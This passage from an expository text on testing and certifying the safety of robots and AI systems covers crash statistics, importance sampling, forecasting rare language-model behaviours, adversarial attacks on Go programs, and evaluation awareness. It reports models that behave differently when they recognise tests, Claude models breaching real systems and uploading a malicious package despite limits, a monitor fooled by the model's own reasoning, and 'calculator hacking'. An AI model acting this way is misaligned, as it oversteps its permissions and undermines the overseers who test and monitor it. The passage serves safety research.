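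Software does make different mistakes. Understanding AI reviewed 78 crashes involving driverless Waymos between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind. In the crashes where Waymo might share the blame, its car had usually stopped in a bad place or for too long. In one case, a routing error sent a Waymo that was not cleared for freeways onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in the right-hand lane. Over two minutes later, a car steering around it collided with a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below.

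All of these figures combine many versions of the software. Waymo pools them because splitting the miles would make each comparison less precise, and it notes that recent versions account for a growing share. But a certificate applies to a frozen policy, so the pooled record describes the current version only if updates have not made the cars more dangerous. Waymo can quickly check whether an update has increased injuries. In a month of 17 million miles, human drivers would have about 64 injury crashes and Waymo's cars about 11, so a bad update would soon show in the crash counts. Deaths are too rare for such a quick check. Even if an update made the cars ten times as deadly as human drivers, they would have about a one in six chance of going a month without a death.

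Routes change as well. The published record covers only surface streets, because Waymo had too few freeway miles for a comparison. In November 2026 the company paused driverless freeway rides nationwide after repeated incidents at construction zones led California regulators to intervene, as Sataua reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). The pause is consistent with an 82% reduction in injuries on city streets, because the two concern different roads.

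The confidence intervals also assume that crashes are independent, but one software fault can affect every car at once. In April 2026, robotaxis run by the Chinese service Apollo Go stopped all over Wuhan, including on freeways, and Understanding AI reports that several crashes seem to have followed. A fleet could drive hundreds of millions of miles before such a fault first appears, and the miles driven by separate cars on the same day are little help in estimating how often it will happen.

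### Adding prior evidence

Engineers usually know something about a system before testing it, from earlier versions, simulations and design inspections. Bayesian statistics can combine this knowledge with the test results, but it normally requires a complete prior distribution over failure rates. Nobody has good grounds for choosing every detail of that distribution, and the details matter most for rare failures, because there is little data to correct them.

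*Conservative Bayesian inference* requires assessors to state only one or two claims they are prepared to defend, such as "we are 90% sure that the death rate is below a tenth of the human rate". The calculation then uses the prior least favourable to the system among all those consistent with those claims. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues set out the approach in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011).

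Suppose the assessors have confidence $\theta$ that the rate is at most $a$, and want to show that it is at most $b$, where $b$ is larger. The cars then drive $n$ miles without a death. A rate of $\lambda$ makes this outcome likely with probability $e^{-\lambda n}$. The least favourable prior puts the whole weight $\theta$ exactly at $a$, because a clean record is less likely at that rate than at any lower one. It puts the remaining weight just above $b$, where the claim is false but a clean record is as likely as it can be. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the claim is true is then at least

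$$\frac{\theta e^{-an}}{\theta e^{-an}+(1-\theta)e^{-bn}}.$$

Let $b$ be the human death rate and $a$ a tenth of it. With $\theta=90\%$, the probability reaches 95% after 76 million miles without a death, compared with 275 million for the classical test. With $\theta=50\%$, it takes 300 million, slightly more than the classical test. The extra miles support a stronger kind of statement, because the Bayesian 95% is a probability that this particular claim is true.

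Most of the reduction in testing comes from the assessors' confidence before the test, so a buyer should ask for the evidence behind that confidence. Waymo's record on serious injuries would be a reasonable source, though crashes that cause serious injuries could have different causes from fatal ones. Relying on the previous software version's record is more doubtful, because it means assuming that the update did no harm, which is often what the test is meant to check.

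A single death changes the calculation. Being 90% sure that the rate is below a tenth of the human rate is compatible with being 90% sure that it is exactly zero. A death rules out zero, so the least favourable prior, which puts the whole 90% there, then gives the claim no support. The assessors can fix this by also stating a minimum rate for any real car. If they set it at 1% of the human rate, the required mileage after one death is about 500 million, which is more than the 435 million of the classical test.

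### Making failures more frequent

In a simulator, testers can make dangerous situations more common and then correct for the change. This is called *importance sampling*. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of an episode $x$ under ordinary conditions and $q(x)$ its probability in the changed simulator. Each failure in the changed simulator counts with a weight of $p(x)/q(x)$, and the average weighted count estimates the ordinary failure rate:

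$$\Pr(\text{failure})=\mathbb E_{x\sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf 1\{x\text{ is a failure}\}\right].$$

Suppose somebody steps out of a blind doorway directly in front of the delivery robot in 1 delivery in 50,000, and the robot fails to stop in half of these cases. Its failure rate is then 1 in 100,000. The testers change the simulator so that somebody steps out in 1 delivery in 5, which raises the failure rate to 1 in 10. Stepping out is now 10,000 times as likely, so each failure gets a weight of 1/10,000.

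A test of 1,000 episodes will produce about 100 failures. The estimate is this 10% failure rate multiplied by 1 in 10,000, which gives the correct rate of 1 in 100,000. The number of failures typically varies by about 9.5 from one test to the next, so the estimate has a standard error of just under 10% of its value. Ordinary simulation would also need about 100 failures for this precision, which would take about 10 million episodes at a rate of 1 failure in 100,000.

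The saving depends on knowing how the robot fails. Suppose it also walks people into a glass door that its sensors can't detect, in 4 deliveries out of 100,000. The true failure rate is now 5 in 100,000. If the testers don't know about the glass door, this failure stays as rare in the changed simulator as in reality. In about 97% of tests with 1,000 episodes, no glass-door failure affects the result noticeably. The estimate is then about 1 in 100,000, a fifth of the true rate, with an apparent error of 10%.

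In most of the remaining tests, a single glass-door failure appears in an episode where nobody stepped out of the doorway. Its weight is 1.25, because such episodes are slightly rarer in the changed simulator than in reality. That one failure raises the estimate to more than 1 in 1,000, about 25 times too high. Importance sampling is correct on average, but many of its estimates are too low and a few are far too high. The usual standard error does not show when an estimate is too low, because it is calculated only from the failures that the test produced.

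Running some ordinary episodes as well protects against this, but ruling out rare failures takes many of them. To rule out an unknown type of failure with a rate of 1 in 100,000, testers need about 300,000 ordinary episodes without such a failure, whatever they have learned about the doorway. Simulated episodes can't reveal the glass door if the simulator doesn't contain any glass. Importance sampling reduces the error from running too few episodes, but it doesn't correct an inaccurate simulator. If people step out of real doorways twice as often as the testers assumed, the estimate for that type of failure will be half what it should be.

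### Searching for failures and measuring their rate

For a complicated policy, nobody knows in advance which situations to make more common. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues proposed a way to learn them. A good policy fails too rarely to provide examples, so they collected failures from earlier versions saved during its training, which fail often. They trained a network on those failures to predict, from the starting conditions of an episode, how likely the agent is to fail. To find failures, they drew many starting conditions and ran the agent from those with the highest predicted chance of failure. To estimate the failure rate, they sampled high-risk conditions more often and corrected for this with importance weights.

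In tests on a simulated humanoid and a driving game, this method found failures and estimated their rates in minutes to hours, while ordinary testing took days. It works as long as the final policy fails in roughly the same conditions as the weaker ones. A policy that learned to drive fast late in training may crash in new ways, under conditions the predictor rates as safe, and the estimate is then wrong for the same reason as in the glass door example.

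*Adaptive stress testing* searches for the most likely way a system can fail. A second program controls everything random in the simulator, such as sensor noise and the movements of other aircraft, and learns to make the tested system fail. It gains reward for causing a failure and loses reward for using improbable disturbances. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues used the method to find near-collisions in simulations of an aircraft collision-avoidance system (*Adaptive Stress Testing*, 2020).

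Such a search helps engineers by finding plausible failures to repair, but it is much less useful for estimating how often the system fails. Suppose it finds a sequence of events that leads to a crash and has a probability of one in a billion. If no other sequence leads to a crash, the crash rate is one in a billion. If 10,000 other equally likely sequences do, the rate is about one in 100,000. A search that finds nothing is also hard to interpret, because the program may have looked in the wrong places. Testers can check this by planting known faults in a copy of the system and counting how many the search finds, though hidden faults may be harder to find than planted ones.

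*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) used learned opponents to estimate crash rates for driverless cars. The opponents were the simulated cars around the tested one. Most moments of driving are uneventful and teach an opponent nothing about causing crashes, so the researchers removed those moments from the training data. The opponents could then learn when to make a risky manoeuvre, such as cutting in. They drove normally the rest of the time, and the importance weights corrected for their rare risky moves. A real car then drove on test tracks in Michigan among virtual traffic controlled by these opponents. The method made evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

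Applying even the smaller factor to RAND's first row would reduce 275 million miles to 275,000, which a test fleet could drive in a few weeks. But the weights come from a model of how human drivers behave, so any error in that model carries over to the estimate. Estimates of deaths are especially sensitive to such errors, since deaths often involve drunk or speeding drivers, whose behaviour is poorly represented in ordinary traffic data.

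Later work has tried to cover more types of failure. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, 2025) trains a diffusion model, the kind of network used to generate images, to generate episodes. Training starts with ordinary episodes and moves in stages towards ones that end in failure. On simulated robots, the method needed fewer samples than older methods and found a wider range of failures. This addresses the main weakness of importance sampling, but the method can still miss some failures.

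Simulators have improved too. In February 2026 Waymo presented one, built on Google DeepMind's world model Genie 3, that can generate scenes its cars have hardly ever encountered, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road. Finding a failure in such a scene is useful, but estimating how much it adds to the overall failure rate also requires knowing how often the scene occurs, which the simulator does not provide.

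### Forecasting from the worst cases in a small test

A developer may likewise test a language model on a few thousand prompts before releasing it to people who will send it billions, so a harmful answer that never appeared in the test can appear every day in use. Unlike a robot, though, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so testers can often calculate how likely a particular harmful answer is without waiting for the model to give it.

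Jones, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic use this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). For each test prompt, they estimate the *elicitation probability*, the chance that the prompt produces the harmful behaviour. This probability is tiny for most prompts. They then forecast how high it will be for the most dangerous prompt among a much larger number than anyone has tested.

Jones and colleagues rely on *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in a sample follow one of a few simple patterns, even when the rest of the distribution is complicated. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability $p$ into a score, $-\ln(-\ln p)$. Among the highest-scoring prompts, the logarithm of the share of prompts above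 a given score falls roughly linearly as the score rises. They fit a line to the top of the test sample and extend it to higher scores.

For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, 1 in 100 has an elicitation probability above 1 in 10,000, and the most dangerous prompt has one of 1 in 1,000. Extending the line gives:

| Number of prompts | Elicitation probability of the most dangerous prompt |
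|---|---|
| 1,000 (tested) | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 2% |
| 1,000,000 | 5.4% |

If the developer sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 test prompts, probably none of the answers would be harmful. The forecast is that, among a million users, at least one is likely to send a prompt that produces a harmful answer about once in 20 attempts.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on behaviours such as giving instructions for dangerous chemicals and choosing actions that gain power. The forecasts predicted when these behaviours would emerge at up to 1,000 times as many prompts as the test had used. This is useful because a developer can seldom check a forecast directly before release. But extending a line so far magnifies small errors. If the most dangerous test prompt in the example had an elicitation probability of 0.05% instead of 0.1%, the forecast for a million prompts would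 fall from 5.4% to 1.4%.

The forecast also assumes that users send the same kinds of prompts as the testers did. If one user in a million knows a trick that makes the model obey any request, a sample of 1,000 prompts is unlikely to include anything like it, so the straight line does not account for it. People who want harmful answers will also search for such tricks and share the ones that work.

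In *Efficient Prediction of Pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) study how the chance of at least one success, whether a correct answer or a harmful one, grows with repeated attempts at the same task. They point out statistical weaknesses in the usual method of fitting a curve to a few attempts. Their own method models how task difficulty varies and gives more attempts to the hard tasks, which makes better predictions from the same number of samples. This method is more relevant than Jones and colleagues' forecast when the danger comes from one persistent user rather than many ordinary ones.

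A robot maker could apply extreme value theory to near misses, as road-safety researchers do. It would score each delivery by how close the robot came to hitting someone, then extrapolate from the closest passes in the test to a distance of zero. This works for collisions that develop gradually, because the same causes also produce many near misses. The robot that can't detect glass has no near misses with a glass door, because whether it hits one depends on whether its route goes past one.

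### Probabilities below the reach of sampling

Wu and Hilton, in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), compare ways to estimate the probability of an output that never appears in the sample. They used small language models with one, two or four layers and several precisely defined distributions of input text. For each model and distribution, they asked how often the model would rank a particular word fragment as the most likely to come next. They chose fragments for which this happened between once in 100,000 inputs and once in a billion, and established the true rates by running about 4 billion inputs. Each method could then use only as much computation as it takes to run about 65,000 inputs. If the true rate is one in a million, 65,000 random inputs have a 6% chance of containing at least one example.

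They tested two approaches. The first, importance sampling, uses the model's gradients or a guided random walk to steer inputs towards ones that produce the rare fragment. The second, *activation extrapolation*, records the numbers inside the network on ordinary inputs, fits a probability distribution to them and calculates how much of that distribution would produce the rare fragment, without searching for an input that does.

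Importance sampling did better than activation extrapolation, and both did better than ordinary sampling. Activation extrapolation is still of interest for safety because it might work where a search cannot. If a model misbehaves only when its input contains a secret password, a search has almost no chance of finding the password. A method based on how the network combines its inputs could in principle still calculate the probability of the bad behaviour. Wu and Hilton's versions of activation extrapolation are too simple for this, and their results are for models far smaller than those in use.

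The method also needs an exact description of the input distribution. Wu and Hilton could write theirs down, as a tester can for a simulator's random number generator. Nobody can write down the distribution of prompts that a billion people will send, or of everything that might happen in front of a robot in a corridor. In those cases, an estimate of one in a billion is reliable only if the assumed distribution is accurate to within one part in a billion for the inputs that matter.

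## Testing where conditions differ from training

A certificate based on 300 failure-free deliveries in offices applies only to offices. If a hospital buys the robot, no calculation on the office data can show how much the change matters. Testers can learn a good deal from a *stress test*, in which they deliberately change the conditions and measure how the failure rate changes.

### Changing one condition, then several

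The testers begin by listing the ways in which use may differ from the test. For a hospital, the list might include dim corridors at night, more people, wheelchairs, wet floors and brakes that have worn since the test. Porters and nurses will think of differences that the engineers miss. The testers then vary each condition separately and in combination. Here are some invented results:

| Conditions | Deliveries with contact |
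|---|---|
| As in the original test | 0.5% |
| Dim light | 0.8% |
| Twice as many people | 0.9% |
| Dim light and twice as many people | 4.5% |

If the two effects added up, the last figure would be 1.2%. It is much higher because the robot detects people later in dim light and has less room to swerve in a crowd.

Testing every combination of conditions soon requires too many deliveries. Five conditions with three levels each make 243 combinations, and showing with 95% joint confidence that the failure rate is below 1% in all of them takes about 205,000 deliveries without a failure. A dozen well-chosen combinations can include every pair of levels, and showing the same for those takes about 6,600. However, this smaller set may miss failures that occur only when three conditions are unusual at once.

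Raising each condition in steps also helps, because it shows how fast safety declines. If the contact rate goes from 0.5% to 0.6% and then 0.8% as the corridors fill up, the hospital will have some warning before the robot becomes dangerous. It will have none if the rate stays at 0.5% and then jumps to 30%. These results are easier to use than the PAC-Bayes bound for a limited shift, because a buyer can count people in a corridor but can't calculate the divergence between offices and hospitals. They cover only the conditions on the list, so they are not a guarantee.

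### Skilled agents with the wrong goal

A condition can be missing from the list because it never varied in training, so nobody noticed it. Suppose corridors in the training buildings were dark only when they were empty. One robot might learn to speed up when nobody is near, and another to speed up in the dark. Both would get the same certificate, however many new deliveries were tested in similar buildings. If somebody then walked down a dark corridor, only the second robot would speed up.

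In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) study agents that keep their skills in new conditions but use them to pursue the wrong goal. They distinguish this failure from a loss of capability, where the agent gets stuck or acts senselessly, and argue that goal misgeneralisation may be more dangerous because a capable agent can do more harm.

Their best-known example is the CoinRun agent that ran past the moved coin to the end of the level. To find out what goal it had learned, they made the end wall permeable. In all 114 episodes in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. Yet the critic, which estimates future reward, gave the highest value to positions just before the wall, so anyone who inspected only the critic would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

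Researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze game, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 episodes. Nothing in its training had indicated whether colour or shape mattered. In another game, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, which required keys, and the training levels had twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers tested it on levels with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect keys it didn't need.

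Success rates can hide an agent's failure to pursue the intended goal. In *CoinRun* (2023), a study named after the game, an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline that moved right and jumped at random got it in 55.50%. The agent probably reached most of those coins by accident on its way to the wall.

Testers can look for such failures by separating features that went together in training, for example by putting people in a dark corridor and leaving a bright one empty. This takes only a few episodes once somebody has noticed that the features went together.

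### Opponents who search for weaknesses

Conditions can also get worse because someone is trying to make the policy fail. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. Their first opponent was trained with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. When KataGo played without search, this opponent won 99.9% of games by tricking it into ending the game early.

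They then added a rule that prevented this trick and trained a new opponent, which lured KataGo into forming a ring-shaped group of stones and captured the whole group. The new opponent loses to amateurs, but it won over 97% of games against KataGo, even when KataGo searched deeply enough to be superhuman. Training the opponent took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. Games against strong human players would have put KataGo's loss rate near zero, which would have been correct for those players.

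Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* KataGo's developer had already added examples of the ring attack to its training. The original attacker never won against this version, but after some retraining it won up to 92% of games. The researchers also trained KataGo against nine successive attackers and built a new Go program on a different type of network, but newly trained attackers beat both. The table gives some of the results, including one from *Beyond the Board*, an account of the same work. "Visits" are the positions KataGo examines before each move, and a few dozen are enough for superhuman play.

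| KataGo's defence | Attack | Visits | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original ring attack | 10 million | 72% |
| Known attacks added to training, 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Same | Same | 65,536 | 27% |
| Same | New attack without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| Known attacks added to training, 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Final attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
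| Same | Attacker trained separately | 512 | 81% |

The defences helped somewhat, as attackers won less often against a defended program that searched deeply. An attacker who can't query the program freely would also have a harder task. But people can learn to play the ring attack themselves, and it works against other Go programs without retraining.

A good result against known attacks is weak evidence that a policy will withstand new ones. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) tested six defences against 432 trained attackers and found little overlap between the strongest attackers for each defence. A standard set of attacks can miss the strongest attack on a given policy, so testers have to search again for each one they test.

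Random disturbances are no substitute for such a search. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) studied game-playing agents whose opponent could remove some of their available moves. Training with random removals improved the average score only from −2.45 to −1.82, and making the random removals persist did not help. Similarly, a robot that copes with random sensor noise may still fail when someone deliberately shines a torch into its camera.

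### Models that recognise a test

A language model is also a policy, since it chooses what to write or do next from what it has read. Its developers usually test it on invented scenarios. The ability to recognise such scenarios as tests is called *evaluation awareness*. If the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, running more of the same scenarios will only give a more precise measure of how it behaves in tests, not of how it behaves in real use.

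*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked twelve models to tell test transcripts from real conversations. Each model's score is how often it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each company's family scored highest. The scores depend on the questions used, because a question that works well for one model can work badly for another.

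Smaller open models are worse at recognising tests, and some of them seem to recognise only the format. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested 37 of them in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*. The best scored 0.714, against 0.819 for people. The best score fell to 0.622 on prompts where a test-like format no longer implied a test.

Nayan and colleagues also measured how a test-like setting affects behaviour by giving 35 models harmful requests with different framings. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests, 13.2% when the prompt mentioned a grader, and 12.2% when it described the situation as real. Calling the situation hypothetical raised compliance by 30 percentage points in one model. Nayan and colleagues describe benchmark results as an optimistic limit on how safe a model is in use, but the average figures don't support this, since models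 were slightly more careful when told that the situation was real. Evaluators have to measure the direction of the effect for each model and kind of harm.

Some tests of the strongest models are already hard to interpret because the models recognise that they are being tested. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, withheld the full results of a test suite for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model often remarked that the scenarios were tests (quoted in Willison, 2025). *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes a similar passage about Claude Opus 4.6. The outside evaluator Apollo Research found no serious misalignment in its preliminary tests, but the model showed so much awareness of being tested that Apollo did not believe the tests could provide much evidence either way.

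Counting a model's remarks about being tested can understate how often it recognises a test, because it may do so without mentioning it. According to the news site Forkast, Apollo found such remarks in 16% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model could be recognising fewer tests, or only mentioning them less often.

Tests can greatly underestimate a model's harm rate if the model behaves differently when it detects a test. Suppose a model classifies 99% of tests and 5% of real conversations as tests, never does harm in those cases, and does harm in 10% of the others. Testers will measure a harm rate of 0.1%, but the rate in use will be 9.5%. A confidence bound computed from the tests would not account for this difference.

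### When a "simulation" was real

Mistaking real use for a test can be just as dangerous. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during security exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it.

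Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the first three of these incidents in July. The company then thought they were closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe their targets were part of the exercise. By September, it had instead concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards the conclusion that let them continue, and that the company had relied too much on what the models wrote about their beliefs.

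Part of the evidence came from a stress test that changed one condition at a time. The researchers replayed the incidents from chosen points with small edits. For Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target, they measured how often it went on to interact with the company's systems:

| Edit to the transcript | Runs in which the model continued |
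|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing that the company was real | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system forbidding access | 23% |
| A message from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

This model's behaviour depended on whether it seemed to have permission, and hardly at all on whether the target was real. Mythos 5 stopped only when the evidence that it was on the real internet was unambiguous. Anthropic's pre-release tests missed these problems because they never combined mixed signals about whether the environment was real with a task that had no permitted solution.

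Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, and the company suspects that this biases its models towards assuming they are in a simulation when unsure. If so, this is another training coincidence, like the coin at the end of the level.

The company then recreated the situation in a simulation and ran each model 150 times. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for the newer Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after stating that the environment was fake, which was true in this experiment. Their rates therefore don't show how often they would do harm on a real system they recognised as real. An automated tester also tried to provoke bad behaviour, so all three rates are probably higher than in ordinary use.

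### Rehearsing a release with past conversations

Developers can make a test resemble real use by building it from past conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) do this in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They take a random sample of real conversations with the current model, remove identifying details and cut each one off after a message from the user. The new model writes the next reply, and an automated grader checks it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The share of bad replies is the forecast of how often the new model will misbehave in use. Once the model is released, they run the same grader on real conversations to check the forecast.

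The method largely avoids the problem of recognisable tests. When asked to classify transcripts, GPT-5.2 labelled at least 98.9% of those from conventional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of those from real conversations. It labelled simulated conversations as tests at close to the rate for real ones.

The forecasts used about 1.3 million conversations and covered several releases in the GPT-5 series. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. In the categories that OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts also covers, the simulation was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts. Predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones.

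A factor of five is a large error when a policy is near its limit. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was also closer to the actual rate than an assumption of no change in only 11 of 20 categories, though it did better among the categories that changed most (8 of 11). The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2.

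Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real technical environments, which engineers can reduce. If the environments had matched perfectly, the worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. Outsiders can use the method too, although the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44 when public conversations from 2023 and 2024 replaced OpenAI's own records.

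Some cases remain out of reach:

- *Rare failures.* If something goes wrong once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million has only about a 10% chance of containing it.
- *New abilities and new uses.* Past conversations contain no requests for things that the old model couldn't do.
- *Long interactions.* The method tests one reply at a time, so it may miss how a user and a model influence each other over many turns.
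- *Actions with consequences.* An untested model can't safely send real emails or delete real files, so something has to imitate the result.

To imitate such results, Williams and colleagues gave a second model access to past records and copies of the code, and had it invent the software tools' responses. When another model tried to pick the real transcript from a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to chance. But a convincing response can still be wrong. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) used simpler imitations to test customer-service agents. The tests caught failed tool calls and a faulty configuration before they reached customers, but didn't cover delays, lasting changes to data or other side effects.

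The old model's replies remain in the conversation and can also matter. Li and colleagues found in *EvalDetectBench* that models judged some companies' transcripts more test-like than others', and that regenerating up to the last nine messages did not remove this difference. Developers should therefore use conversations with a model from the same family where they can.

A robot maker could do something similar with recorded deliveries. The recording shows what the robot saw, so the maker can check whether a new policy would have braked. But if the new policy turns left where the old one turned right, the recording can't show how people would have reacted.

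### When varied training transfers

Policies often cope with conditions they were never trained on, particularly after varied training. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which introduced CoinRun, reports that agents trained on enough levels learn a nearly optimal policy for all CoinRun levels. Varying the coin's position during training also makes agents less likely to pursue the wrong goal. In Langosco and colleagues' experiments, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced this failure. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could then find them anywhere in the level.

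The Claude incidents are recent evidence for the same view. Anthropic took a version of Mythos 5 from midway through training and continued training it on a wider range of exercises in respecting limits, such as impossible tasks in which the model was rewarded for giving up. It then scored the models for biased reasoning in scenarios that were not part of training, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10. The average was 5.2 for the midway version, 4.1 for the released Mythos 5 and 2.8 for the version with the extra exercises. Biased reasoning had also declined in the company's newest models before anyone there was tracking it closely.

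This is good evidence that varied training helps, but the variety has to include the feature that will change. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on many different levels, but the coin was always in the same place. In their maze game, they moved the goal around within a corner region, and the agent kept relying on location until that region was quite large. KataGo trained against nine rounds of varied attackers, and a tenth round still beat it.

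A maker can measure transfer by leaving one kind of variation out of training and then testing on it. If a robot trained on different lighting, floors and crowds also copes with wheelchairs it has never seen, that is some reason to expect it to cope with hospital beds. If it fails, the buyer knows that each new condition needs its own training and test.

### Watching for unfamiliar inputs after release

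A released policy needs a monitor, because conditions the tests missed will first appear in use. A typical monitor scores how unfamiliar each input is, for example by its distance from the training data or by how much the outputs of several networks differ on it. When the score passes a threshold, the robot slows down or calls a porter.

It is easy to set the alarm threshold too low. If a detector raises false alarms independently in 0.1% of ordinary steps, 63% of 1,000-step deliveries will have at least one. It is better to record the highest score in each of several hundred ordinary deliveries and choose a threshold that only 1% of those scores exceed. Even then, if 1 delivery in 1,000 is unfamiliar and the detector catches 90% of those, only about one alarm in twelve will be genuine, and porters may respond more slowly as a result.

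Detectors also miss changes that leave every part of the scene familiar. A coin in the middle of a CoinRun level looks like any other coin, which may be why elaborate detectors did worse there than a simple rule of asking for help when a level is taking a long time. Testers can stage unfamiliar situations and count how many the detector catches in time to prevent harm, as they would to check a bumper switch.

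The monitor for a language model is often a second model that reads the first one's text and actions. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. When the researchers removed that reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. In another incident, the monitor detected the harm only because the model's reasoning mentioned it. Running the monitor with and without the reasoning would have caught both incidents.

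Simple counts can also reveal a change in conditions, without a neural network. If 1% of the test deliveries used a ramp but 20 of the first 100 hospital deliveries do, the certificate no longer describes the robot's work.

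## Comparing safety methods rather than single policies

Certificates and stress tests apply to one trained policy. If a supplier will retrain the robot for a hospital's corridors, or update it every few months, the hospital also needs to know how often the supplier's training method produces an unsafe policy. The future policies don't exist yet, so the evidence has to come from a sample of training runs.

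### The training run as the unit of evidence

Each training run starts from random network weights, and the agent explores by trying random actions. Experimenters control these choices with a number called a *random seed*. Changing only the seed can make training produce a bad policy instead of a good one.

Suppose a maker trains five robots with five different seeds, tests each for 10,000 deliveries and finds that all five are safe. Those 50,000 deliveries are strong evidence about the five robots, but they come from only five runs of the method. The Clopper-Pearson bound works for runs as it does for episodes. With none of the five unsafe, the upper limit on the share of unsafe runs at 95% confidence is $1-0.05^{1/5}$, or about 45%, so nearly half of the method's future robots could still be unsafe. Testing the same five robots for longer doesn't lower this limit, but training more robots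 does:

| Training runs, none unsafe | Upper limit on unsafe runs at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The CORE-RL tests, with one run per algorithm and task, belong in the first row.

The training runs must also vary in everything that will vary later. If all five robots trained in the same 20 buildings, and none of those buildings has a glass door, all five may fail at glass doors. The 45% limit then applies only to retraining with new seeds in those 20 buildings. To cover retraining in other hospitals, the maker has to draw a new set of training buildings for each run.

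Recent studies often have only a handful of runs. The published instructions for *SB-TRPO* (2025), a method for keeping cost at zero, use five seeds. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) went from three seeds to six and found similar rewards and costs. This suggests that the averages are stable, but six safe runs are still consistent with an unsafe-run rate of up to 39%. Even fixing the seed may not make a run repeatable. In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026), reruns of a simulated racing task with identical settings could diverge substantially.

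Averages over runs can hide the unsafe ones. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the *interquartile mean*, which drops the best and worst quarter of the runs before averaging, so that a few odd runs don't distort a comparison. This is sensible for return, but if 4 of 20 runs produce dangerous robots, the interquartile mean of cost leaves out all four.

The share of training runs that produce an unsafe policy matters less to a maker who certifies every new policy before use. An unsafe policy then usually fails the test instead of causing an accident, so the share mainly indicates how much retraining to expect.

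### Safety Gym and its successors

Many comparisons of safe reinforcement learning methods use Safety Gym, which OpenAI released in November 2019, or one of its descendants. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, describes its 18 tasks, in which a simulated robot must do a job while avoiding hazards. The layout changes at random in every episode, so a policy can't succeed by memorising one route. The paper proposes three measures: the final policy's return, whether it keeps to its cost limit, and the average cost over the whole of training.

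They were surprised to find that CPO did poorly compared with Lagrangian methods, which adjust a penalty on cost during training. A theorem shows that each CPO update nearly satisfies the constraint, but Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, point out that the practical version relies on approximations that can lead to bad updates. They extended Safety Gym with new robots, camera images and multi-agent tasks, and used the resulting benchmark to compare 16 algorithms in 54 environments.

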